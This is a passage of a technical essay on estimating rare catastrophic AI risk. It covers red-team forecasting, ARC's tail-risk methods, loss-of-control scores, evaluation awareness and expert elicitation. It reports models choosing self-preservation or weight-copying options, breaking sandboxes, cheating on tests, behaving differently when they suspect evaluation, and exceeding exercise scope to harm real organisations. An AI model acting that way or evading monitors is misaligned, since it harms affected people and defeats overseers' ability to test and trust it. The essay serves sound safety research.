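The 3/n rule applies only when testers draw their trials at random from a fixed pool. Suppose instead that ten people spend a month trying to get a model to help with a chemical weapon, choosing each attempt in light of the previous ones and dropping approaches that look hopeless. If all 3,000 attempts fail, the rule would put the probability of an attempt succeeding below one in a thousand. That bound would not be valid, because the testers did not sample from a fixed pool of inputs, and another team would have tried other things.

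A red-team search can overstate or understate the risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that people who optimise for bad behaviour can find cases too rare to come up in practice. They can also miss likelier cases because they attack in the wrong place or their search gets stuck.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, suggests a way to define the missing rate. It treats a red team as a process that produces inputs, and defines the rate as the probability that this process produces an input on which the model behaves catastrophically. That probability can be very small, and nobody can rerun a human team's month thousands of times to measure it. But if a language model writes the attacks from a fixed instruction, each attack is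 an independent draw from the same distribution, and a researcher can draw as many as the budget allows.

### From near misses to a forecast

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, built their method on this kind of automated red team. They took 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They then tested whether the results from a small sample of the queries could predict those from a much larger sample.

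An ordinary test records only whether the model's reply was harmful. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that the model refuses once may produce a harmful answer on the ten-thousandth try. The paper calls the chance of a harmful reply to a given query its elicitation probability, p. A query with p = 10⁻⁴ is 100,000 times as likely to produce a harmful reply as one with p = 10⁻⁹, though a single reply to each would almost certainly be harmless. In most of the experiments, the researchers computed the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it, which takes far less computation than sampling thousands of replies.

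The next step is to convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity, so extending a straight line through the scores never produces a probability above 1. Jones and colleagues then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of only three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is large:

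log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. To forecast the worst query in a deployment of n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. They then convert this score back into a probability.

In practice, the score rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁴. A line through these two points gives the other rows of the table.

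| Share of queries | Elicitation probability of at least | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | −2.63 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | −2.22 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | −1.81 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 | −1.41 | Forecast |

No query in the test had more than a slight chance of producing a harmful reply, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce one about once in 60 tries. The forecast is sensitive to the few measurements it is based on. If the second measurement had been 0.00003, the forecast in the last row would be about 0.003, nearly six times lower.

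Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel distribution over the other two types partly by analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of the model's error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power increases. They suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the best is a similar kind of optimisation. The main test of this choice is whether the forecasts are accurate.

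### How accurate the forecasts were

When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about harmful information were within a factor of ten of the true value. By comparison, after 900 trials without a failure, the 3/n rule would still allow up to 300 failures in 90,000. The improvement comes from measuring how close each query came to succeeding.

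The paper compares the method with a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ones. It measures error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The table also gives each average error as a factor.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, ten highest scores | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful information | 1.7 (factor of 50) | 2.4 (factor of 250) |
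| Share of queries above a set probability, harmful information | about 0.8 (factor of 6) | 3.3 to 4.0 (factor of 2,000 to 11,000) |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 (factor of 20) | 2.5 (factor of 300) |
| Highest probability of choosing a misaligned action | 0.06 (factor of 1.15) | 0.12 (factor of 1.3) |
| Share of system prompts that induce a misaligned action | 1.05 (factor of 11) | 4.1 (factor of 13,000) |

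The first row combines results from four models and evaluation sets of different sizes. In these tests, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 with evaluation sets of 100 queries to about 1.3 with sets of 1,000.

The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The method underestimated the worst query less often than the baseline did (34% of the time against 72%), but still too often for its forecast to serve as an upper bound. A claim that the risk is within a numerical tolerance would need a margin added to the forecast, and the paper leaves uncertainty estimates to future work.

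The third row, the chance that at least one reply is harmful when every query gets one reply, is closest to what a developer wants to know. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful reply. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

All these results concern particular sentences or key words, and a model can convey the same information in many other ways. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checking whether the key word appeared anywhere. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17. But 500 replies are too few to distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from zero, so these forecasts covered a much narrower range.

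### Power-seeking and self-preservation

Requests for harmful information are a problem of misuse, so the last two rows of the table are more relevant to misalignment. Jones and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, about three kinds of behaviour: seeking power, avoiding being taken offline, and copying the model's own weights or other important information to an outside location. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave the model the role of an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, with various personalities, and measured how likely it was to choose the misaligned option under each prompt.

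A developer would most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test makes the model prefer the misaligned option. In those cases, the average error for the worst prompt was 0.19 (a factor of 1.5), against 0.28 for the baseline. This advantage over the baseline disappeared when the researchers combined ten questions about the same kind of behaviour into one measure. It was harder to forecast how many prompts would make the model prefer the misaligned option. The average error was about a factor of 11, but the baseline was useless for this.

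These are good results for a narrow task. The errors for the worst prompt are small partly because the model must choose between two options, so the probabilities are often far from zero, which leaves less room for errors of several powers of ten. Jones and colleagues also warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work. For example, an agent with access to a company's servers could gain power in many ways that the questions don't describe.

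### What the straight line can miss

Every test in the paper drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source, but real users change their behaviour as they learn what a model can do, and attackers adapt to its defences. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much wording can matter. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a 5 × 10⁻¹² probability of giving a harmful reply to one request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For one rewording, the probability was 1.5 × 10⁻³, some 300 million times higher. A forecast for one set of phrasings can therefore be badly wrong for another set that most people would consider equivalent.

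Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to measure elicitation probabilities without settling on one harmful sentence in advance. It uses importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They shift the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) in a direction associated with harmful replies, which gives an unsafe version of the model. They sample replies from this version and weight each one by

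probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version.

If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely as the original model to give a certain harmful reply, each occurrence of that reply counts as one thousandth. Averaging these values over all the samples, with harmless replies counted as zero, gives an unbiased estimate of the original model's probability of giving a harmful reply. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights and an AI judge that can recognise harm. Angell and colleagues tested it on single replies from fairly small models that do not reason at length before answering.

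They too used the estimates to forecast the worst of a set of unseen queries, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split 7,725 reworded queries at random and used 30% to predict the other 70%, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. This is a much easier test than predicting behaviour in a deployment a hundred times larger than the evaluation.

Jones and colleagues checked their method on deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. They argue that going from there to billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. This is plausible if the worst queries in a large deployment are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the test, but the argument fails if they are of a different kind. If one query in ten million contained a detail that made a model pursue a hidden goal, a test of 1,000 queries would have a one in 10,000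 chance of including such a query. Without one, the ten highest scores would show no sign of the goal. At a billion queries a day, the model would pursue the goal about 100 times a day.

### Estimating a probability without finding a bad input

ARC wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour even when nobody can find an input that causes it. Its formal target is

P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x is drawn from D.

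Here D is a distribution of inputs, M(x) is the action the model M suggests for input x, and C is a catastrophe detector, a program that outputs 1 if the action would be catastrophic and 0 if not. ARC calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must not happen even once.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an example showing that the probability of an output can sometimes be estimated without finding an input that produces it. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is computationally infeasible. But we know from how the function works that its outputs behave as if they were random, so we can estimate the probability of any particular string at about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

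ARC hopes to do the same for neural networks. In its illustration, the detector responds only if an action is extreme in 20 ways at once. If researchers could find the internal feature behind each of these and see that it is active on 1% of inputs, they could multiply the probabilities and get (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. Fault trees use the same arithmetic, and this estimate depends just as heavily on the features being independent. If one hidden goal activated all 20 features together, the true probability could be close to 1%.

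ARC gives an example of how badly this can go wrong. Suppose a network computes the same complicated yes-or-no value twice and checks whether the two results agree, which they always do. An analyst who models the network one layer at a time, without tracking where each value came from, would treat the results as two independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of agreement. ARC considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for this and other reasons, and presents it mainly because it is easy to explain.

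Building the detector is a separate problem, which ARC does not know how to solve. The detector must have a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophic action, and a useful model must be able to operate while almost never triggering it. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine each proposed action. The trusted system would have extra time, could question the stronger model, and would be instructed to flag anything it does not understand.

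If the weaker system had a small chance of spotting each catastrophic action, the estimate would be too low but might still separate a dangerous model from a safe one. If it could never spot some of these actions, and the stronger model could identify them, a dangerous model could look perfectly safe. False alarms could also make dangerous and safe models hard to tell apart. ARC has given the detector low priority because it thinks the estimation methods are more likely to fail.

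ARC's goal is to notice when a model would sometimes cause a catastrophe deliberately. Even if ARC succeeds, it might not produce an accurate probability. Computing such probabilities accurately for arbitrary functions is at least NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. ARC expects a deceptive model to occasionally mistake a test for a real situation and act, which would give that model a higher probability of catastrophe than an honest one. A developer could decide not to deploy a model on this basis, even if the result didn't support any particular bound on the risk.

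The distribution D also limits the method. A deceptive model might misbehave only after an event that testers can't reproduce, such as the publication of the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. If D assigns no probability to inputs that reveal such an event, even a perfect estimate of the probability of misbehaviour under D would leave out this risk.

### Progress on small networks

ARC acknowledged in 2024 that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, and Wu and Hilton published the comparison soon afterwards. They tested language models with one, two or four layers on eight artificial types of input, such as random strings of English words. The rare event was the model predicting one particular token (a word or a piece of one) as the next. They established the true probabilities by running about four billion random inputs, and chose events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and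 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these events even once.

The importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that produced the token, then corrected the estimate for the effect of that search. ARC's main alternative recorded the model's final activations on random inputs and split each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 real samples into about four billion synthetic ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the alternative because importance sampling is a form of red-teaming and fails when the search doesn't find the inputs that matter.

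Later work on the same test has made the ranking less clear. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often gives an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real application. ARC's method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate.

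Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on activations. It breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, each bringing the activations closer to those that produce the token, and multiplies the steps' estimated probabilities. It did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, ARC's method did better because its estimates are biased upward. A developer trying to keep a catastrophic risk below a limit would usually prefer that bias.

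ARC has since outperformed sampling in a simpler setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights and random inputs. Its algorithm uses the weights to track averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the activations from one layer to the next, without running the network on any inputs.

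The researchers compared the algorithm with ordinary sampling on a similar computing budget, enough for 5,695 samples. The algorithm's typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of around two in a million, which is a hundred times too rare to measure with that many samples. It outperformed the other methods until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer than that.

The result shows that a network's internal structure can be used to estimate the probability of an event that sampling would miss. But these networks are untrained, and the guarantees depend on random weights. Training introduces the kind of structure that could make a model dangerous, and Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem. They think a solution will probably need information about how training produced the weights. The networks in their main experiments have a few hundred thousand weights,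 whereas commercial language models have many billions.

### A score that ranks models

The methods above estimate the probability of one narrowly defined output. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses something closer to catastrophic misalignment. It calculates a loss-of-control score by multiplying three factors: misaligned motives, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. The researchers multiply them because they think a model must have all three to escape control. Each factor combines results from several of the 29 tests, which cover topics such as power-seeking, hacking and deception.

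The researchers compared the scores of 13 models with the models' behaviour in 400 simulated cases, each a long task with an opportunity to do something harmful and hide it. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful objective and a monitoring model missed it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Across individual pairs of model and scenario, it was 0.57. The scores are therefore useful for predicting which models will do worse in the long simulations, but less useful for predicting which scenarios will cause failures. With only 13 models, the 0.84 estimate is imprecise. Its usual 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, even if the five related Qwen models are counted as independent.

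A correlation measures how two sets of numbers vary together, regardless of their absolute size, so it would still be 0.84 if every failure rate in the study had been a thousand times lower. The scores range from 0.06 to 0.17, but they are products of test results on different scales, not probabilities of 6% to 17%. They do not match the failure rates even within the study. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, failed in 32% of the simulated cases, which is higher than any of the scores.

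If researchers fitted a line to convert scores into expected failure rates, it would apply only to those 400 cases. Some of the cases also give the model the bad motive. In one, the system prompt tells the model to keep a hidden copy of malicious code before deleting the original. Converting a simulated failure rate into a real probability requires knowing how often such situations arise in use and how often a failure in one leads to catastrophe. Suppose one session in a million resembles the simulations and one failure in a thousand is catastrophic. A failure rate of 32% then implies about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ catastrophes per session. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, the true rate could be anywhere between 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁶.

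A developer can also use the score to choose between models or decide what to fix, without knowing any model's absolute risk. For example, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B against the motives on which it had scored badly and told the monitor which kinds of evasion to look for. Together, these changes reduced the failure rate from 32% to 22%.

### How far the forecasts reach

The most specific claim these methods support today is something like this: if a given automated red team sends this model 90,000 queries about a given substance, the query most likely to produce a given harmful sentence has about a 2% chance of doing so. Past forecasts of this kind were right to within a factor of ten about six times out of seven. The claim covers a defined behaviour on a defined distribution of queries, and extends to 100 to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. This is more informative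 than reporting that a red team found nothing.

A similar claim about catastrophic misalignment would need a detector that recognises the catastrophe and a distribution that includes the circumstances in which the model would cause it. If the model received a billion queries a day, covering a single day of use from a test of 1,000 queries would also require extrapolating a millionfold.

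## What a passed test shows about a model that can recognise tests

The 3/n rule and forecasts from red-team tests both assume that a model responds to an input the same way in a test as in real use. A model that can tell the two apart may respond differently. Bayes' rule shows how much this possibility weakens a clean test record as evidence.

### Two explanations for a clean record

Consider two models. One is safe everywhere. The other, which we can call test-dependent, behaves well when it suspects a test and badly when it doesn't. Suppose that an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is test-dependent and a 90% chance that it is safe, which is odds of 1 to 9. After n clean tests, Bayes' rule gives

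new odds = old odds × P(n clean tests, given test-dependent) ÷ P(n clean tests, given safe).

The safe model passes every test, so its probability of passing is 1. If the test-dependent model recognises every test, its probability of passing is also 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 9 however many tests the developer runs.

Now suppose that a test-dependent model has probability s per test of mistaking the test for real use and misbehaving. After n clean tests, the odds that the model is test-dependent are the old odds times (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is one in a million and the model passes a million tests, this factor is about 0.37, and the probability that the model is test-dependent falls from 10% to about 4%. The table gives the result for other values of s.

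| How often the test-dependent model slips | Probability that the model is test-dependent, after a million clean tests |
|---|---|
| Never | 10% |
| Once in 10 million tests | 9.1% |
| Once in a million tests | 3.9% |
| Once in 100,000 tests | about 1 in 200,000 |

The assessor does not know the slip rate. A million clean tests put it below about three in a million with 95% confidence, but the rate could be low because the model is safe or because it is very good at recognising tests. Suppose the assessor splits the 10% equally between a model that slips once in 1,000 tests and one that never slips. Ten thousand clean tests practically rule out the first. This raises the probability of the second slightly, from 5% to 5.3%, and further clean tests will not lower it.

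The tests also do not measure how often a test-dependent model misbehaves in deployment. If it does so once in 1,000 interactions, an assessor who still sees a 4% chance that the model is test-dependent should expect about 4 × 10⁻⁵ incidents per interaction, which is 13 times the 3/n bound. If the model is test-dependent, the true rate is more than 300 times the bound.

### How often models suspect a test

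The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, discusses a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and a wary model might raise the same question during ordinary work. If a model suspected a test 96% of the time in both tests and real use, it would not be recognising tests. Measuring how well a model distinguishes the two therefore also requires knowing how often it suspects a test in real use.

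AISI's alignment tests check whether a model chooses to do harm when it has the opportunity. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) set up four models as coding assistants within an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed cases. AISI cautions in *Investigating models for misalignment*, which covers three Claude models, that its method might miss a model that acts only when it is confident of success. Such a model would also have shown no sabotage in the coding-assistant tests.

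Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but said that this suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

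Better training or better test recognition could explain the drop from 39% to 3.1%. Suppose, for illustration, that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios too, and broke the rules only when it didn't suspect one. All the breaches would then be in the other 4% of scenarios, where the breach rate would be 3.1 ÷ 4, or about 78%, twice the overall rate for Mythos 5. The published average is also consistent with suspicion making no difference to the model's behaviour, in which case the breach rate without suspicion would be 3.1%.

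XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in a set of cybersecurity experiments. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they knew they were being evaluated.

Test recognition may also grow during training without anyone intending it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a small training run in which the model's awareness of being tested increased even though researchers had first removed all the examples that showed such awareness. If this is typical, a slip rate measured on one generation of models will be too high for the next, and the same number of passed tests will be weaker evidence.

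### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would otherwise. Anthropic asks for this in its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act. Let k be the rate of misbehaviour in deployment divided by the rate in tests. After n tests without misbehaviour, the 95% upper bound on the deployment rate is 3k/n. If k is 1, recognising tests does not affect the estimate. If a model misbehaves in deployment but never in tests, k is infinite and the tests give no bound.

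One small experiment shows how researchers might begin to measure k. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a test environment with a tempting opportunity to cheat. In some runs, peralice added an opening line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. The added line cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

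The ratio for Fable 5.2 is about 5. If k were 5, a million clean tests would support a bound of 15 in a million instead of 3, which is tolerably weaker. But peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single environment. Both rates were also measured in tests, so the model may have been suspicious even without the extra line, and the ratio between real use and tests could be larger.

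Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. As far as peralice could tell, the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about equally often, and only the behaviour in recognisable honeypots has changed much. Judging the new model by the honeypots would therefore have overestimated the improvement.

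Even a well-measured k for cheating might not apply to catastrophic behaviour. Researchers can measure the ratio only for misbehaviour that is common enough to count in both settings. A model with a dangerous goal might have much more reason to behave differently in a test than a model that takes shortcuts in its code.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that suspecting a test affects their behaviour. In its automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

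These scores do not give a value for k. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. However, Opus 5.5 scored lower for awareness than Mythos 5.2 and broke out of the sandbox about as rarely, which is weak evidence that suspicion of being tested does not explain most of the improvement since Mythos 5.

A model's stated suspicion that it is being tested may be a poor guide to its behaviour. In *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an independent researcher examined 32,000 runs of six models and found that whether a prompt resembled a test or real use predicted changes in the models' refusal rates more reliably than any awareness of being tested they expressed in their reasoning. The results are correlational, so something else about the prompts could have caused the changes.

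Suspicion of being tested can also accompany worse behaviour. In 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

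In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

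Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even though the model thought nobody real would be hurt. The odds calculation supports this. A model that is safe everywhere would rarely behave this way, so one failure in a test can shift the odds more than a million passes. The incident also shows that a model can wrongly conclude it is in a test and therefore do real harm. For such a model, a low rate of misbehaviour when it does not suspect a test would not be enough to make it safe.

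### Making tests harder to recognise

Developers can try to build tests that a model cannot distinguish from real use. Suppose that a test-dependent model mistakes a fraction u of the tests for real use, and in those tests misbehaves at its deployment rate d. Its slip rate is then

s = u × d,

so n clean tests support a 95% bound of 3/(u × n) on d. If half the tests pass for real use, a million clean tests give a bound of six in a million. If only 4% do, the bound is 75 in a million. Realistic tests therefore provide what ordinary clean tests lack, a connection between the slip rate and behaviour in deployment.

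OpenAI has tried to create tests that a model can't recognise by replaying real ChatGPT conversations, but a model could notice the same differences in tools that made some of the forecasts inaccurate. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

The replays predict common misbehaviour fairly well, which suggests that k is close to 1 for that kind of behaviour. They are less informative about catastrophic behaviour because ordinary conversations seldom give a model the opportunity for it. Tests that stage such an opportunity are more relevant, but a model can recognise them more easily, which lowers u.

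Researchers can also estimate u by reading a model's internal states. If the readings were reliable, a developer could count only the tests in which the model showed no sign of suspicion. Researchers can also suppress the activity associated with suspicion and see whether the model behaves worse. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour increased, which suggests that ordinary tests had understated the model's misalignment.

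In a later Claude model, the same kind of intervention made the model voice less suspicion that it was being tested but had little effect on misalignment. Suspicion may not have mattered much to that model's behaviour, or the intervention may have suppressed the model's remarks about being tested more than the suspicion itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Estimating the probability of a slip directly from a network's internals would remove the need to observe one, but so far the methods for doing this work only on small networks.

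### Evidence from deployment

Only real use can directly show how often a test-dependent model misbehaves in deployment. If such a model misbehaves once in 1,000 real interactions, and monitors notice every case, 10,000 clean interactions reduce the probability that the model is test-dependent from 10% to about one in 200,000. A million passed tests are far weaker evidence if such a model misbehaves in only one test in a million.

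The advantage disappears if the model misbehaves only when it gets a rare opportunity. If opportunities come once in ten million interactions, 10,000 interactions without misbehaviour barely change the odds. Deployment also exposes people to the risk that the developer is trying to measure, and the first observation that distinguishes the two models could be the catastrophe itself. OpenAI monitors its models during internal use, which provides some evidence before public release, but a sufficiently capable model could do serious harm there too.

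Searching logs for smaller incidents is safer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth.

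The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The resulting rate, less than one in a hundred million, does not measure how often models misbehave in deployment. Many of the transcripts came from evaluations and training, and the search set aside 98% of the total, so relatively few may have offered any opportunity to reach a real system. The count could also be too low if Claude shares blind spots with the models it reviewed.

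## Structured expert elicitation

When a developer cannot settle a question by testing, it can ask experts. Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining, scoring and combining their probability judgements. Experts can consider factors that model tests don't measure, such as how fast capabilities are growing and how much care companies take. How useful their estimates are depends on their calibration, meaning how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of 100 unrelated events a 10% chance, about ten of them should happen.

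### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, one of the most thoroughly tested elicitation procedures. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain that the analyst asks each expert two sets of questions. One set covers the quantities the analyst wants to know and cannot get from data. The other consists of seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not know.

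For each question, the expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the lowest number, an even chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many questions, the true answers should fall into the bands in those proportions.

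The calibration score shows how surprising the actual pattern would be if the expert were perfectly calibrated. The analyst first calculates

statistic = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in a band, p is the share that should have, and the sum runs over the four bands. Suppose that out of ten answers, two fall below the expert's 5% quantile, two fall above the 95% quantile, and three fall in each middle band. The statistic is then

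20 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] ≈ 6.2.

The analyst compares this with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, the standard reference for four bands, although the approximation is rough with only ten questions. The resulting p-value, about 0.10, is the expert's calibration score. It means that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly about one time in ten. The table shows how quickly the score falls as more answers land outside the expert's range, assuming the misses are split equally between the two ends and the other answers equally between the middle bands.

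| Answers outside the 5–95% range, out of ten | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Four misses look bad for someone who expected one, but ten questions are too few to rule out bad luck. The same proportions over 20 questions would give a score of about 0.006.

An expert could earn a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores how informative the answers are. The analyst sets a background range for each question and calculates

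information = Σ p ln(p/r),

where r is the share of the background range that lies in each band. If the range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores only 0.04.

The model weights each expert in proportion to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. If the narrow expert has a calibration score of 0.10 and the vague one has 0.83, the narrow expert gets almost four times as much weight. But if the narrow expert misses six answers out of ten, their calibration score is 0.002 and they get about a fifteenth of the vague expert's weight. The model gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff, which is chosen so that the combined forecast scores as well as possible. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions.

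### How well the weighting works

Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that organisations such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency commissioned between 2006 and March 2015. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, meaning that their calibration score was at least 0.05. In seven studies, no expert reached that score. The best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's, so a panel's answer can depend heavily on which experts the analyst relies on.

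Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. That comparison favors performance weighting, because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the result. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,000 if the two methods were equally good.

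However, on questions that had not been used to set the weights, the calibration score of the performance-weighted forecast was only about 75% of the score under equal weighting. It still scored higher overall because it was about twice as informative. Performance weighting therefore gives narrower but somewhat less accurate ranges. This suits someone who wants a useful best estimate, but a regulator who wants an upper limit on a risk may prefer equal weights.

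Analysts turn to experts because they cannot observe the quantity they want, so they can seldom check the final answer. They have to assume that an expert who does well on seed questions, which have checkable answers, will also do well on the others. For AI, an analyst can find seed questions about benchmark scores or company spending, but there are no past losses of human control to ask about. Seed questions also test only the expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and ten or twenty questions cannot show whether an expert who calls an event a one-in-a-million chance should have said one in a thousand.

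### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

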